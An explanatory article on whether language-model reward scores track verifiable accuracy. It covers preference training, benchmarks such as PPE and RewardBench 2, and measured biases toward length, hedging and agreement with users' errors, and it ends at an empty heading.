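# Whether reward-model scores for language model outputs track verifiable accuracy

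## What a reward-model score measures and how to compare it with accuracy

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, called the score or reward. Developers train most reward models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. They then use the scores where collecting a human judgement each time would cost too much. One major use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which further trains a language model to write answers that score well.

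Verifiable accuracy is the share of answers that pass an objective check, such as a comparison with the known result of a maths problem or a test suite for a program. People tend to prefer a correct answer when they can recognise one, so reward-model scores and accuracy often rise together, though they can also diverge.

Several techniques raise scores without changing the language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, can change every answer that follows. In-context regeneration puts earlier answers into the prompt, sometimes with criticism or their scores, and has the model write a new answer.

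RLHF changes the language model's weights. Developers usually restrain this training with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution over answers differs from another. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If a model used to give each of two answers half the time and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The penalty is partly meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

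### Training on pairs of answers

A reward model's training data consist of pairs of answers because raters find it easier to compare answers than to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a person may have no idea whether an answer is worth 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential version of this method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a model built from GPT-3. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are fairly noisy.

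To build the reward model, engineers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a small one that outputs a single number. They connect these numbers to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1.0 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), about 73%, and a difference of 2.0 gives about 88%.

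Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the resulting loss for each pair, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the network scores A 1.0 above B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Minimizing the average loss over all pairs amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

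The 73% is the predicted chance that a rater will prefer one output over the other. It reflects correctness only to the extent that raters noticed it and let it decide their choices. A score of 2.0 on its own does not predict even a rater's choice. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct, and an application that needs that probability must add a calibration layer to convert the scores.

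### What pairwise training leaves open

A reward model might score the right answer to one question 2.0 and a wrong answer 1.0, then score the right answer to a second question −3.0 and a wrong answer −4.0. Each right answer scores 1.0 higher than the wrong one, so the loss is the same as if both questions had scores of 2.0 and 1.0. Yet the wrong answer to the first question scores four points higher than the right answer to the second.

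The training objective allows a reward model's scores to shift by a different amount for each prompt, because the loss contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Both functions predict the same preferences. Best-of-N picks the same answer under either one, but a rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 1.5" can keep different answers.

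The zero point is therefore a convention. OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the answers its contractors had written averaged zero. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gives zero a meaning by letting raters reject every answer. Rejection scores zero, so an answer's score is the log-odds that a rater would choose it over no answer. Without such a reference point, best-of-N can return the least bad of several poor answers. In the paper's experiments, the number of these failures more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32. Even with the reference point, the score measures how likely a rater is to accept an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

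Comparing answers to different prompts can also help determine the score levels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explores such comparisons and notes that no theory requires raters to compare answers to the same prompt. Training on absolute ratings also works, because a regression loss penalises a shift away from the rated level.

In practice the free offset carries some information about answer quality but is not a reliable measure of it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored human-rated answers with six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. On one dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts, while the human ratings showed essentially no such variation. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes this variation, but when they did so and kept the top 30% of a pool of answers,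 the pass rate of the kept answers fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. The offsets evidently held some information about which prompts the answers tended to satisfy, even in the models whose training objective did not fix them.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that the scale of a reward model's output depends on its training objective, so a margin of 0.8 on one model is not equivalent to a margin of 0.8 on another. Researchers commonly normalise the scores before comparing reward models.

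### Exact checkers and LLM judges

An exact checker compares a final answer with the key, or runs the code, and returns pass or fail. Unlike a pairwise score, a pass means the same thing on every question. But exact checkers have a narrow scope. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used small verifier programs in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, to check instructions such as answering without the letter "u". They inspected every maths item by hand because software that extracts final answers from free text is brittle. A final-answer checker also passes solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning.

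An outcome reward model falls between a checker and an ordinary reward model. Developers train it on answers labelled correct or incorrect. Its output is an estimated probability of correctness, so its zero point and units have a meaning. But the estimate is a learned prediction and can be wrong even when a checker could determine whether the answer is correct.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt contains the grading standard, which can explicitly include correctness. Judges give many answers the same grade, a problem that reward models with continuous outputs mostly avoid. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge and found that it produced only about 20 distinct grades and tied on two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers. Modrzejewski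 and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled grades per answer from two Claude models and still got ties on 27% and 36% of pairs.

Preference and correctness are different targets, so a good test set tests them separately. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) introduced PPE, which has one part with 16,038 human preference pairs and another with 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that have verifiable correctness labels.

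### Three meanings of "tracks accuracy"

Saying that scores track accuracy can mean that the reward model ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy in nearly this way, as the share of answer pairs for a prompt that the model puts in the same order as the true reward does. This is different from verifiable accuracy, which is a property of the answers. The paper's measure and best-of-N both depend only on how the scores rank the answers, not on the size of the gaps between scores.

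Tracking accuracy can also mean that scores correlate with correctness over a pool of answers to many questions. A scorer can achieve this by recognising easy questions, even if it can barely tell better from worse answers to the same question. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 chat prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole pool but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest out of four gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, but Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 maths problems from PPE with right-or-wrong labels. There the correlation was 0.38 over the whole pool and 0.30 within problems, and the share of the possible improvement was 30%. The gap between the correlations is smaller because correctness varied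 mostly between answers to the same problem, so recognising easy problems helped less.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, shows that a high pooled correlation can guarantee little about how well an evaluator picks the best candidate. In a constructed example, two evaluators score three candidates on three tasks, and both have a correlation of about 0.954 with the truth, but one picks the best candidate on two tasks and the other on none. Viola also proves that with K candidates per task, a correlation r guarantees anything about the picks only if 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. For a choice among 32 answers, r must exceed about 0.953. This bound describes the worst scorer that could have that correlation, and an ordinary scorer may do much better.

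In the remaining sense, scores track accuracy if the mean score rises when, and only when, an intervention such as a new system prompt raises accuracy. A reward model can rank answers to the same question well and still fail to do this. Suppose an intervention turns two wrong answers right, raising each one's score by 0.5, and turns one right answer wrong, lowering its score by 2.0. All three scores move in the right direction, but the total score falls by 1.0 even though the number of correct answers rises by one.

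In the opposite case, called the "surrogate paradox", a change raises the score, the score correlates with the real outcome, and yet the outcome gets worse. The term comes from clinical trials, where a drug can improve a laboratory marker and still harm the patient. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a test for it. The test uses answers from the original system to estimate how judge scores relate to outcomes, then checks on a small labeled sample from each changed system whether the predicted outcomes are still right on average. On 4,961 chat prompts, the predictions held for a system with an engineered prompt but failed for one set up to be unhelpful, whose average outcome was 0.31 below the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcomes were grades from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the test can catch a mismatch between two graders. The same procedure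 would test a score against verifiable accuracy if a checker replaced GPT-5.

### Splitting a rise in the mean score

When correctness labels exist, simple arithmetic shows how much of a rise in score comes from additional correct answers. Take 100 answers before and after some change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60, averaging 2.0 | 62, averaging 2.8 |
| Wrong answers | 40, averaging 1.0 | 38, averaging 1.8 |
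| Mean score of all 100 | 1.60 | 2.42 |

The mean score rose by 0.82. Correct answers originally scored 1.0 higher than wrong ones, and the share of correct answers grew by 0.02, so the two extra correct answers account for 0.02 of the rise. The other 0.80 comes from higher scores for both correct and wrong answers.

In general, let p be the share of correct answers before the change, c their mean score and w the mean score of the wrong ones. Let p′ be the share of correct answers afterwards, and let Δ stand for "after minus before". Then

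change in mean score = Δp × (c − w) + p′ × Δc + (1 − p′) × Δw

The first term is the part due to accuracy, and the other two are the part due to score changes within each group. In the example, the three terms are 0.02, 0.496 and 0.304. If the score gap between right and wrong answers changes, the split depends slightly on whether one uses the old gap or the new one, so a careful analyst states which.

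The formula also limits how much of the rise accuracy can explain. If all 100 answers had become correct at the old score levels, the mean would have risen by 0.40, to 2.0. We can therefore tell, without checking any new answers, that a rise of 0.82 cannot come from accuracy alone. The figures are still compatible with the reward model scoring every right answer above every wrong answer to the same question, both before and after.

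Some of the 0.80 may reflect clearer explanations, which readers value but a checker doesn't measure. But wrong answers gained as much as right ones, which suggests the gain came from something both groups share, such as length or style. The terms can also have opposite signs. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% while right and wrong answers each scored 0.3 lower, the mean score would fall by 0.20.

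Prompt offsets cancel out of the total change if both sets of answers respond to the same questions, but they can distort the gap c − w. If all answers to an easy question are right and score 5, and all answers to a hard question are wrong and score 1, the pooled gap is 4, even though neither question shows whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. This problem can be avoided by sampling several answers per question and computing the gap only within questions that have both right and wrong answers.

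The other problem arises when the intervention changes the prompt given to the reward model. Adding a new system prompt or a set of earlier attempts may shift the prompt's offset even if the answers are identical. Scoring both sets of answers against the user's original question removes that source of error.

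## Scores given to fixed answers whose correctness is known

A simple test of whether scores track accuracy is to have a reward model score a set of answers that have already been checked for correctness. These answers have not been optimised for high scores, so the test shows how well the model recognises correct answers under fairly easy conditions.

### How Preference Proxy Evaluations works

The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) tests reward models on fixed answers whose correctness is known. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took its questions from five existing benchmarks. MATH contains competition maths problems, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA has multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, MBPP-Plus has short Python tasks with test cases, and IFEval tests instruction following.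 They drew up to 500 questions from each benchmark and had a language model answer each one 32 times. They did this with Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

All 32 answers to a question come from the same model, so the right and wrong ones look much more alike than answers from different models would. If the right answers came from a strong model and the wrong ones from a weak model, a reward model could do well just by giving higher scores to the strong model's style.

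The researchers then dropped every question for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because choosing among those answers could not affect accuracy. They also dropped most questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right answers. This left 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers. PPE covers questions that the answering model sometimes gets right, so a reward model's results on it may not hold for an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions.

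PPE's measures of reward models include pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For pairwise accuracy, the researchers drew five pairs of answers per question, each with one right and one wrong answer, and counted how often the right one scored higher. Guessing gives 50%. For the AUC, they first rescaled the 32 scores for each question to run from 0 to 1. The AUC is the chance that a right answer chosen at random from the whole benchmark has a higher rescaled score than a wrong answer chosen the same way.

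PPE takes its remaining measures from a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the reward model's top-scored answer among K samples is correct as K goes from 1 to 32. It reports the curve's highest point, its value at K = 32, and the average squared gap between the top-scored answers and the best available answers.

A reward model can order most pairs of answers correctly and still give its highest score to a wrong answer. Suppose 16 of 32 answers to a question are right, which makes 256 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If one wrong answer scores highest and every right answer scores above the other 15 wrong ones, only 16 pairs are in the wrong order, so pairwise accuracy is 94%.

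### Results by benchmark

The table shows pairwise accuracy, in per cent, for some of the scorers that Frick and colleagues tested. All of them date from 2024 or earlier. The number before "B" in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Scorer | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
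| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68 | 70 | 57 | 58 | 62 | 63 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 | 61 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 as an LLM judge | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Length baseline | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

The reward models' scores carry some information about correctness, but usually not much. The best of them ranked the right answer first in 69% of pairs on average, and most of the others did so in around 60%. With about 500 questions per benchmark, a gap of two or three percentage points between two reward models may be due to chance.

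Reward models' performance depends heavily on the subject. InternLM2-7B-Reward is the second-best reward model on MATH but scores below chance on code, while the OffsetBias model is the best on code but below most of the others on MMLU-Pro. Size doesn't reliably predict performance either, since Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, has the same mean as ArmoRM, with 8 billion.

No reward model got above 59% on GPQA, which may be partly due to the dataset's labels. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right about 25% of the time, and questions it guesses on can pass the 10% filter. Some answers labelled correct may therefore contain poor reasoning, and a reward model that gives poor reasoning lower scores loses accuracy. The LLM judge got only 63% on GPQA, compared with 86% on MATH.

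The length baseline gives longer answers higher scores, so its 31% on MBPP-Plus implies that the wrong programs tended to be longer. It predicted human preference better than correctness, agreeing with voters 61% of the time on English prompts in PPE's other part, which consists of human votes between pairs of answers.

How well a reward model separates correct answers from incorrect ones also depends on which model wrote them. Athene-RM-70B had an average AUC of 0.71 on answers from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, 0.67 on those from Claude 3 Haiku and 0.65 on those from GPT-4o mini. Frick and colleagues had expected a stronger model's answers to be harder to judge.

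When the reward models chose from all 32 answers, Athene-RM-70B picked a correct one 64% of the time, averaged over the four answering models. InternLM2-7B-Reward did so 55% of the time, and the length baseline 39%. Choosing from more answers did not always improve accuracy. With Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward's accuracy peaked at 56.5% and fell to 46.2% when it chose from all 32.

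### The regret of choosing by score

In November 2026, Viola reanalysed the PPE data to ask what a reported correlation implies about the choices a reward model makes. The quantity of interest is decision regret, the amount lost by following the evaluator instead of making the best possible choice:

regret = average over questions of (best available outcome − outcome of the chosen answer)

In PPE, an outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every question has at least one right answer among its 32 answers. The best available outcome is therefore always 1, so the regret is the share of questions on which the reward model picks a wrong answer. Athene-RM-70B's success rate of 64% means a regret of about 0.36.

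Viola fixed the hypotheses and method before reading any scores, but did not publicly time-stamp them. The audit covered 14 scorers, including the length baseline, on each of the five benchmarks, for a total of 70 validations. For each validation, Viola computed the correlation between scores and correctness, pooled over all answers to all questions. The highest of the 70 correlations was 0.473. As explained earlier, a correlation must exceed about 0.95 to guarantee anything about a choice among 32 answers.

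The real reward models did far better than the worst case behind that threshold. Viola also used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings agree completely, to check which statistics ranked the reward models correctly by regret. The median tau over the five benchmarks was 0.64 for the pooled correlation and 0.86 for pairwise accuracy. Pairwise accuracy on the relevant benchmark is therefore the better guide for choosing among these reward models for best-of-32, because it compares answers to the same question, as best-of-32 selection does.

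Low regret is impressive only if a trivial rule would do worse. Viola illustrates this with John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct. Critics pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

For PPE, the trivial rule is to pick the same sample number on every question, such as always the seventh answer. On 30 of the 70 validations, the reward model picked correct answers less often than the best such rule did.

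This result is less bad than it sounds, because the comparison uses the best of 32 rules, picked after seeing the results. Each rule amounts to choosing at random, since the seventh answer to one question has nothing in common with the seventh answer to another. The best of 32 such rules typically scores about two standard errors above their average by luck. With 500 questions, the standard error of one rule's accuracy is at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, so luck alone would typically raise the best rule's accuracy by at most about 4.5 points.

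A reward model can therefore beat random choice by three or four points and still count among the 30, so the comparison does not show that the reward models did worse than chance in all 30 cases. Up to five of the 30 may also belong to the length baseline, which nobody would use to find correct answers. The comparison does show that in many of these cases, returning the top-scored of 32 answers gained at most a few points over returning one at random. The rule is not a practical alternative, because nobody knows the lucky number in advance.

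### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and two partner institutions, has 1,865 items. In most of them, a reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and it succeeds if the right answer gets the highest score. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a pairwise test, which leaves more room to tell strong reward models apart. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The answers come from 20 language models and, in some cases, from people.

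Two of the six subsets relate most directly to correctness. The maths subset has 183 questions, ranging from school geometry to college calculus and chemistry. The researchers used majority voting among sampled answers to find candidate items, then checked each one by hand.

The factuality subset has 475 questions. Some of its answers are ordinary outputs, and others come from a model instructed in its system prompt to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept a label only when both agreed. These labels are less reliable than a test suite or an answer key, because both judges can make the same mistake. Requiring agreement also removes doubtful cases, which probably makes the subset easier.

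| Scorer | Factuality | Maths | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge | 75.5 | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.7 | 70.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 | 62.8 | 73.1 |

The top and bottom rows show two generations of reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The newer one scored about 15 points higher on both subsets, so PPE's results for reward models from 2024 probably understate what later ones can do.

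How well a reward model recognises correct maths also seems to depend on the language model it is built on. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B did better on maths than much larger ones built on Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen models are themselves strong at maths.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 63% on PPE's MATH pairs and 70.5% on RewardBench 2's maths subset. A RewardBench 2 item counts as correct only if the right answer scores higher than all three wrong ones, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy on those items is at least 70.5% and probably well above that. It therefore separates right from wrong answers much more clearly on RewardBench 2 than on PPE. PPE's answers to a question all come from one model and RewardBench 2's come from many, which may explain part of the gap, but the questions differ too.

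*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) evaluates on both benchmarks and on JudgeBench, which consists of pairs of answers labelled by objective correctness.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, including MATH, the grade-school maths set GSM8K and the coding set HumanEval+. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. A reward model's average on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers selected with it. The factuality subset predicted these results best overall, and the maths subset predicted results on maths and code particularly well.

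Each data point behind the 0.87 correlation is a whole reward model. The correlation means that reward models which do well on one test tend to do well on another. It does not measure how closely scores track correctness, or how well any reward model does in absolute terms.

Suppose three reward models succeed on 30%, 32% and 34% of four-way items, where guessing gives 25%, and the answers they choose on another benchmark are right 41%, 42% and 43% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of results is exactly 1, even though all three models are barely better than guessing on the first test. Conversely, if three excellent reward models all succeed on about 95% of items, the small differences between them may be noise, and the correlation could be close to zero.

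Malik and colleagues deliberately included reward models with very different scores. It is easier to predict which of two reward models will do better when one of them is poor, so a developer choosing among the top five would probably find the benchmark less informative than its correlation of 0.87 suggests. Viola calculates that a correlation below 0.987 guarantees nothing in the worst case when choosing among 113 candidates. A correlation of 0.87 may still make the benchmark a sensible guide.

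A downstream result is also evidence about correctness only if it measures correctness. Most of the seven benchmarks do, but AlpacaEval 2 relies on the preferences of an LLM judge. PPE's headline correlation, 0.77, describes how well it predicted human preference votes. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 of these votes from people comparing nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained with a different reward model. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than any of the correctness measures did, and the researchers say this is because correctness and preference do not always align.

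RewardBench 2's correlation also applies only to choosing among existing answers. Malik and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they used reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

### The same answer under a different prompt

Poolwise helps to explain another weakness of the pooled correlations in the PPE reanalysis. As described earlier, much of the variation in six reward models' scores on the HelpSteer2 dataset was between prompts, while the human ratings had almost no such variation. On the older HelpSteer dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in scores for all 18 scorers they tested, compared with 26% for the human ratings.

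The true gap on HelpSteer is probably smaller than the measured gap, because only one person rated each answer and random disagreement between raters hides some of the real differences between prompts. Correcting for this raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable a single rater is assumed to be.

Differences in average score between prompts can lower a pooled correlation without changing how a reward model ranks answers to the same question. Suppose half of the variance in scores lies between prompts and is unrelated to correctness, and that scores have a correlation of 0.60 with correctness once each prompt's average is removed. The pooled correlation is then 0.60 × √0.5, or 0.42. PPE's highest correlation, 0.473, may therefore understate how well the reward model that achieved it ranks answers to a single question.

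Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much a score depends on the prompt by scoring each HelpSteer2 answer with different prompts. When they paired an answer with four other prompts chosen at random, its score fell on average by more than three standard deviations for five of the six reward models, and by 1.1 for the sixth. The reward models scored an answer highest with its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Related prompts that asked for something else lowered the score by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Rewording the original prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores.

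These drops are appropriate, since a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. The drops also show that reward models detect whether an answer fits its prompt far more reliably than whether it is correct. ArmoRM matched answers to their own prompts 99% of the time, but on PPE it scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 61% of pairs. The two tests used slightly different outputs of ArmoRM, because Poolwise uses only its helpfulness score. Wrong answers in PPE are normally still on topic, so a reward model can't identify them by their irrelevance.

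Another version of the test replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Even without the user's question as input to the reward model, differences between groups of answers to the same original prompt still accounted for 44% to 59% of the variation in scores. These differences must therefore come from the answers themselves. Answer length is not the main cause, because adjusting for it changed the shares under the original prompts by at most five percentage points.

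Most of what remained had little to do with quality. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The fixed instruction is unlike the prompts the reward models were trained on, so the unfamiliar input may explain some of the drop.

Removing only part of the context also changes scores. In multi-turn conversations, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted everything before the user's last message and scored the same final answer again. Its score changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across the 17 models they tested. Anyone who compares scores before and after a change to the prompt could mistake a shift of this size for a change in the answers.

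## Features other than correctness that raise the score

A reward model can give different scores to equally correct answers. One way to find out why is to edit one feature of a correct answer and score it again.

### A polite phrase added to a correct answer

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used a reward model to score answers to a question about the capital of France. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris" raised the score considerably, although it did not change the answer's accuracy.

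They found the phrase's effect with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent another network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers call these items features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as an expression of thanks. The autoencoders covered six layers of the reward model, with about 32,000 features in each.

To find the features that affect the score, Riggs and Brinkmann took about 155,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and kept the 2,000 with the largest score gaps. They estimated every feature's effect with an approximation that takes little compute, and selected the 300 features that seemed to affect the score most. They then removed these features one at a time from the network's activity and rescored the answers. If removing a feature lowered the score, the feature had been raising it.

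Four features responded to the polite phrase. With one wording of the Paris answer, removing these features lowered the score of some edited versions to that of the plain answer. With another wording, removing them eliminated much of the gain but not all. On this question and three other factual ones, answers also scored much higher when they said that the user was right and the assistant was wrong, even though the user had only asked a question.

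This reward model was weak even for 2024. It had 7 billion parameters, was based on the older language model GPT-J and often failed to separate the answers people chose from those they rejected. A commenter on the post pointed out that the edited answers were unlike anything a chatbot would normally write, so the model might score ordinary answers more sensibly. This is a fair reason not to treat the phrase as typical of how the model works, but a method that searches for high scores can also produce unusual answers.

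### Length, hedging and agreement in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for similar effects. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that did well on RewardBench 2. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, smaller model based on DeBERTa.

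The length test used a right and a wrong solution to each of a set of grade-school maths problems. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. A language model then expanded the right solutions to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would score the right solution above the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer and measured how much less often that answer then outscored a wrong answer stated directly. The sycophancy test measured agreement with a user's mistake. It added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model had got right, and counted how often the answer agreeing with the user scored higher.

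| Reward model | Short right solution scores above wrong (%) | Long right solution scores above wrong (%) | Accuracy lost through hedging (points) | Agreement with user's wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

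The DeBERTa model's 83.7% reflects a preference for longer solutions rather than skill at maths, since the model did no better than chance when solutions were of similar length. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and expanding a right solution made it lose to a wrong one more often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far.

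Hedging lowered scores whether or not the answer was right. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer stated directly only 2.4% of the time. A reward model that tracked accuracy would usually score the hedged version higher, since doubt about a wrong answer is appropriate.

The position of the right answer mattered too. When Fein and colleagues moved it among positions A to D in multiple-choice maths questions, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the reward model.

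### Removing a bias from inside the network

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases without retraining. They took the network's final internal state, a long list of numbers **h**, for answers with a feature and for answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **p**. Subtracting the part of the state that lies along this direction gives a corrected state, from which the network computes the score as usual:

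**h**_corrected = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**

With α = 1, the correction removes that part completely. It almost eliminated the hedging penalty, leaving between −3.6 and 1.8 points. It also raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, but lowered the DeBERTa model's from 83.7% to 46.6%, about chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

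The hedging correction also made Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers depend more on whether it ranked the answers to a question correctly. Before the correction, it almost always scored a direct right answer on MMLU above the hedged version. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time on questions where it did not.

The method was less effective at reducing the effect of option order. It cut the DeBERTa model's variation on the maths questions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged. The method can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to right answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label matched the reward model's own success on the question. The full correction raised the correlation between label and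 success from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The correction did not eliminate sycophancy. On MMLU, it reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%, but it also reduced agreement with right suggestions from 83% to 37% on questions the model got wrong by itself. On the maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose. Agreeing with the user is sometimes correct, and the network apparently has no single direction for agreement that is separate from this useful signal.

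Fein and colleagues also report a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models, which they expect to resist this kind of correction. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others. For all five reward models, answers that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B tended to score higher, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence than the tests on edited answers because the study did not hold quality fixed, so answers in Qwen's style may have been better on average.

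These tests cover only biases that somebody thought to look for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B often gave higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

### A case where extra words lower the score

Adding words to a correct answer does not always raise its score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, used a reward model based on Qwen3-32B to score five answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest. The correct answers "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" scored lower, as did the wrong answers "Rome, GA" and "Rome, also known as The City of Love".

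An ordinary reward model's output is meaningful only at the end of an answer. Nikulkov's training method, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains the model to predict the final score after each token (a word or piece of a word). Plotting these predictions shows which parts of an answer raise or lower the predicted score. In "It is Rome", the predicted score fell during the opening words and rose sharply at "Rome". When the answer added the nickname "the Eternal City", the predicted score fell as the addition began and partly recovered once the nickname turned out to be right.

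The larger base model and different preference data are more likely than the training method to explain the contrast with the Paris example. Nikulkov also trained an ordinary reward model on the same data, and the two models had almost identical accuracy on complete answers (93.6% and 93.5%). Nikulkov's example is a single question chosen as an illustration, so it shows only that a reward model can penalise both padding and errors. Even in this example, three correct answers got three different scores.

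### How preference data teach these features

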